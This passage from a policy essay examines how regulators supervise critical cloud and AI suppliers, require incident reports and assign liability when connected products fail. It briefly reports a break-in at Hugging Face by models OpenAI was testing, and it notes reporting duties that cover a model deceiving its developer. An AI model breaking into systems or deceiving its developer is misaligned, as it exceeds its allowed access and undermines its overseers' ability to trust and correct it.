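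The outage evidence supports the point about uncoordinated components, since the phone feature that kept restarting the insulin pump's faulty app was not designed with pumps in mind. It also supports the point about secrecy, because 95% of the status reports in Wu's registry give no root cause. But much of this secrecy is a choice. OpenAI's engineers knew the cause of the December 2024 outage within three minutes of the first alert, so a law that required an explanation could have obtained one.

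Hidden and scattered development has mattered less in the outages. A data centre with the equivalent of 276,000 top-end chips is visible, and a service with millions of customers has a known owner. Scattered developers did write many of the open-source packages these services rely on, but the failures with the most detailed postmortems each began with a change by one company's own engineers. Scherer partly expected this, because large companies were already buying up AI research in 2014. Regulators therefore know whom to ask about a failure, but they are less likely to know which companies depend on one another.

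Scherer proposed a new agency to certify AI systems. Makers and operators of certified systems would have limited liability, while those of uncertified systems would have to pay for any harm even if they had been careful. This gives companies a reason to submit to inspection without forcing them to. But a certificate describes a system at one moment, and a provider can replace its model overnight. Certifying the login service, the model and the app separately would also miss any fault in how they work together.

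### Supervising critical suppliers

Financial regulators have gone furthest in supervising the links between companies. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial companies, and extends to the technology suppliers they depend on. It requires each financial company to keep a register of its technology contracts. Cen and colleagues could not see these private agreements when they mapped the AI industry from public documents.

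The EU's three financial authorities, known as the European Supervisory Authorities, used the registers to identify critical suppliers. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they considered how important each supplier was to the financial system, which functions it supported and how easily customers could replace it. Their *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, the telephone company Orange and the data-centre owner Equinix. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cloudflare are not on it. A bank that uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud therefore has a supervised supplier, but one that buys them directly from OpenAI does not. The authorities must update the list every year.

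Supervisors can demand a critical supplier's contracts, audit reports and incident reports, and information about its subcontractors. They can also enter its premises and examine its systems. If Anthropic were on the list, they could ask which buildings Claude runs in and who else uses them. Inspecting a building in Memphis would be harder, because DORA allows inspections outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the local authorities do not object.

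Supervisors have less power to change what they find. They can recommend, for example, that a supplier alter how it releases updates, or change contract terms that create a single point of failure. The supplier then has 60 days to accept the recommendation or explain its refusal. If the explanation is inadequate, supervisors can generally name the company in public, but they cannot fine it for refusing the advice. They can fine a supplier for withholding information, resisting an inspection or failing to report on follow-up. These fines can reach 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day it fails to comply, for up to six months, or about 0.5% of a year's turnover in total.

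As a last resort, national authorities can order financial companies to stop using a supplier. Such an order could itself cause harm, because dozens of banks leaving one cloud company might all move to the same rival. DORA requires the authorities to allow time for the move and to consider whether it would interrupt the banks' services.

British regulators have stronger powers over fewer companies. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four, from 13 July 2026. The Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024) explains that regulators can make rules for these companies, order them in writing to do or stop doing something, and discipline them. Each company must assess its resilience within three months of designation and then annually. It must also test whether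 it could keep its services running in severe but plausible situations, and rehearse its incident response with a sample of its customers.

A committee of MPs had urged the Treasury to designate AI companies as well as cloud companies, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). The first four companies designated are all cloud companies, although each also sells access to AI models. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* notes that the law sets no limit on the number of designations, so the Treasury could designate model providers later.

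Supervision of this kind can find problems that inspecting one company's product would miss, such as two competing suppliers operating from the same building. Its cost is harder to judge. Of the 62 organisations that commented on the British rules, suppliers tended to want regulators to rely on existing tests and certificates, while financial companies wanted more information and accountability from suppliers. The regulators made some concessions to suppliers, such as letting them use their existing incident plans and applying the heaviest supply-chain duties only to essential subcontractors.

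Customers may also treat official supervision as a seal of approval and crowd into the supervised companies. The Bank of England evidently saw this danger, since its policy states that designation does not make a supplier more resilient or more suitable than a competitor, and the regime restricts how suppliers can publicly refer to their designation. DORA gives large companies another advantage, because financial companies can keep using a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. Large cloud providers already have one, but a small model provider might not.

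Supervisors have only begun to consider AI itself. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) reports that they have questioned critical suppliers about the most advanced AI models and expect to include the subject in their 2027 examinations. They worry mainly about attackers using AI to find single points of failure, and less about failures in the AI services banks use. But they suggest that banks list their AI components, map their dependencies and prepare for several systems failing at once. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* notes that the statement puts no new legal duties on AI suppliers. DORA affects most of them indirectly, through the audit rights, incident notices and subcontracting terms that banks must put in their contracts.

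Neither regime has been running long enough for anyone to know whether it reduces outages. Both also apply only to finance. The retailer would benefit if supervision led a cloud company to repair something that all its customers use, but the retailer has no right to see what the supervisors learn.

### Whether anyone has to report an outage

Suppose a model provider fails for four hours. A bank's payment checks, a retailer's refunds and a coding tool all stop, but nobody is hurt. Several laws require companies to report incidents, and most of them would not cover this one:

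| Law | Who reports | What they have to report | First deadline | Does the four-hour outage count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Financial companies | Incidents that seriously disrupt an important function | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after noticing it | Yes for the bank, if the disruption is large enough |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, or less for deaths and infrastructure | Normally no |
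| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophic harm, death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Critical safety incidents, much as in California | 72 hours | No |

Duties under the AI laws depend on the harm at the end of the chain, not on how many companies the failure passed through. The EU's act includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly. If the model had helped to dispatch ambulances and a patient had died because it failed, the provider of the dispatch system would have to report the death. An outage that blocks a critical service for an afternoon, however, would be hard to call "irreversible". The reporting duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the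 European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027 for uses like ambulance dispatch.

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the European Commission. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers includes serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model among those incidents, so it may cover the break-in at Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was testing. Under California's narrower wording, a break-in that injured nobody would count only if it amounted to a catastrophe, or if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

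General cybersecurity law fills part of the gap. Under the EU's NIS2 directive and the rules that implement it, a cloud company has to notify the authorities if its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. This covers a model provider only if its service counts as cloud computing. Each company also reports separately, so no one has to report how a failure spread from a data centre to a model, a coding tool and that tool's customers. The reporting laws therefore would not necessarily have revealed the undisclosed causes of the failures on 3 September 2026.

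DORA's first year provides the best evidence of what compulsory reports can show. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents, 29% of which began with a failure at another company. About 8% affected more than ten countries. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 customers, if any. The authorities suggest that quick detection and good safeguards may explain this, but they had no comparable figures from before DORA. They named the critical suppliers only six weeks before the year ended, so the 2025 figures are more useful as a baseline than as a test of supervision.

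The count is of reports, so one failure can be counted many times. Many small banks share one technology supplier, and when it fails, each affected bank has to report unless the supplier files a joint report for them. Wu had to merge such duplicates to count failures, but they are useful to a supervisor looking for common causes. Fifty reports in an hour that name the same supplier would show how far its failure has spread. The European authorities plan to combine the reports with the contract registers, which could also reveal a shared supplier that none of the banks had noticed.

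Reports still miss dependencies that nobody has written into a contract. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, major banks' data centres kept running on generators. Customers could not use the banks' services because internet connections had failed and card terminals had lost power or their connections. Inspectors checking a bank's backup equipment would have found it in good order.

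The quality of the information is uneven too. About 15% of the major incidents that companies reported in 2025 had no final report by the cut-off date, so the analysis excludes them. Some companies entered dates in the field for money recovered. Companies reported no costs for almost 40% of incidents, and the European Supervisory Authorities suspect that some forgot to count staff time.

British financial regulators are extending their own reporting requirements from 18 March 2027 (Spreckley, 2026, *Operational incident, outsourcing and third-party reporting requirements*). The Bank of England expects the data to help identify new critical suppliers and places where a failure could spread (*PS7/26*). British and European authorities have also agreed to alert each other to serious incidents and help with inspections, but the agreement is not binding (Mondaq, *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum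 Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight*).

Extending such duties to ordinary AI outages would add work, but perhaps not very much. Wu's registry lists 303 Anthropic developer disruptions that lasted between an hour and a day, or about 14 a month. A threshold based on the number of customers affected would reduce how many had to be reported. A report due within hours could distract engineers from the repair, so the first notice would have to be short, as it is under DORA. A common threshold would also be fairer than voluntary disclosure. At present, a provider that publishes every fault looks less reliable than one that publishes few, and may lose customers to it.

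How much to keep secret is harder to settle, because a detailed account of a weakness can help an attacker, and companies may be franker if the regulator keeps their reports private. The European authorities publish only anonymous totals. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of California's public records and provides for an anonymised annual summary from 2027. Regulators can learn from such reports, but the retailer can't find out whether its main model and its fallback failed together. A regulator could publish the time of each failure and the shared supplier without describing the weakness.

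SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026 and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so there is no good evidence yet that either has made AI services safer.

### Who pays when connected products cause harm

Liability law applies after someone has suffered harm. The new EU product liability directive, which member states must bring into national law by 9 December 2026, covers products that go on sale after that date. It treats software as a product, including software that customers use over a network. It also treats a digital service as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. If a home robot steers with the help of a model in a data centre, that model would therefore count as a component of the robot, as long as the robot's maker had supplied or approved the connection.

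A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts have to consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. If a phone app drained the battery of an insulin pump sold under the new rules, the pump's maker could not simply argue that the pump had worked as designed. It would have to address what a pump should do when a connected phone malfunctions. A maker also remains responsible for defects in the updates it supplies after the sale.

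If several companies are liable for the same harm, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can then try to recover a share from the others. This helps when the victim can't tell which component failed first. Scherer warned that the number of contributors to an AI system would make it hard to identify those most responsible, but noted that courts had long ago worked out how to divide liability among the makers of car parts. The directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence, with protection for trade secrets, and presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect, or that the defect played a role in the harm, once the victim shows that this is likely.

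The directive would do little for those affected by most of the outages. It compensates only people, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. A retailer that loses a day's sales because a model provider is down cannot use it, nor can a customer who is annoyed that her chatbot has stopped. Whether the retailer can recover its losses depends on contracts and national law, and suppliers commonly use contracts to cap what they owe. The Commission also proposed a separate directive to make claims for harm caused by AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

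Companies that may have to pay compensation have a reason to test components together, which no reporting duty gives them directly. But a company that may have to pay for everyone's mistakes will prefer suppliers rich enough to reimburse it, and those are likely to be the few that everyone else uses. The directive eases this problem slightly by letting a manufacturer agree in a contract not to seek reimbursement from a small software company. This makes it easier for the small company to sell its software, but the manufacturer must then pay the full compensation itself. No court has yet heard a case under the new rules, so any effects on safety or the choice of suppliers are predictions.

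### Separate rules for three kinds of system

Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner, two legal scholars, think that a single liability rule cannot fit all AI. In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they propose a different rule for each of three situations:

- **A single algorithm acting for someone:** whoever uses it is liable for its wrongful acts, much as an employer is liable for an employee's.
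- **A person and an algorithm whose contributions cannot be separated:** the law treats them as a joint enterprise, and the organisations behind it are liable for what it does.
- **Many interconnected algorithms:** a fund that the industry pays into compensates the victims, because nobody can identify which algorithm was responsible.

The rule for single algorithms may change little in simple cases. A tribunal has already held Air Canada liable under existing law for its chatbot's false promise of a reduced fare. The rule could matter more when an algorithm does something its owner took reasonable care to prevent, because the victim would not have to prove the owner was careless.

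The case for a joint-enterprise rule is stronger. After the 737 MAX crashes, investigators spent years arguing over how much the pilots and the software had each contributed. If the law treated the cockpit as one unit, families could be compensated without anyone having to settle this. The rule would also make it harder for organisations to shift blame to the nearest person, as Elish thinks they tend to do. But an organisation that pays either way may have less reason to find out which part of its system needs repair.

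A compensation fund would suit failures like the Flash Crash, when many trading firms withdrew at once. Shipping already has an international fund that compensates victims of oil-tanker spills when the shipowner's insurance is not enough. Companies that receive oil by sea pay into it, even if they had no connection to the ship. But the leaking tanker is easy to identify. Most of the AI outages described in postmortems also had a traceable cause, and several others look untraceable only because companies have kept their records private. Using a common fund to cover those others would reward companies for withholding records. The fund would need the power to demand records and to recover its money from any company found to be at fault.

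Deciding which rule applies would also be difficult. The retailer's refund system has a model that acts for the retailer, an employee who relies on what the model shows her, and several companies' programs that depend on one another. After a harmful mistake, each company would argue for the rule that cost it least. The rules would have to define their terms clearly enough for a victim to know whom to sue.

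No legislature has adopted the whole scheme, so there is no record of how it works. Its effects would depend heavily on how the fund set its charges. If every company paid the same rate, a retailer that kept an independent fallback would subsidise others whose main and backup models ran in the same building. Charging more for shared dependencies would reward independence, but the fund would first have to know what each company depends on, and outside finance no one collects the contracts that would show this.
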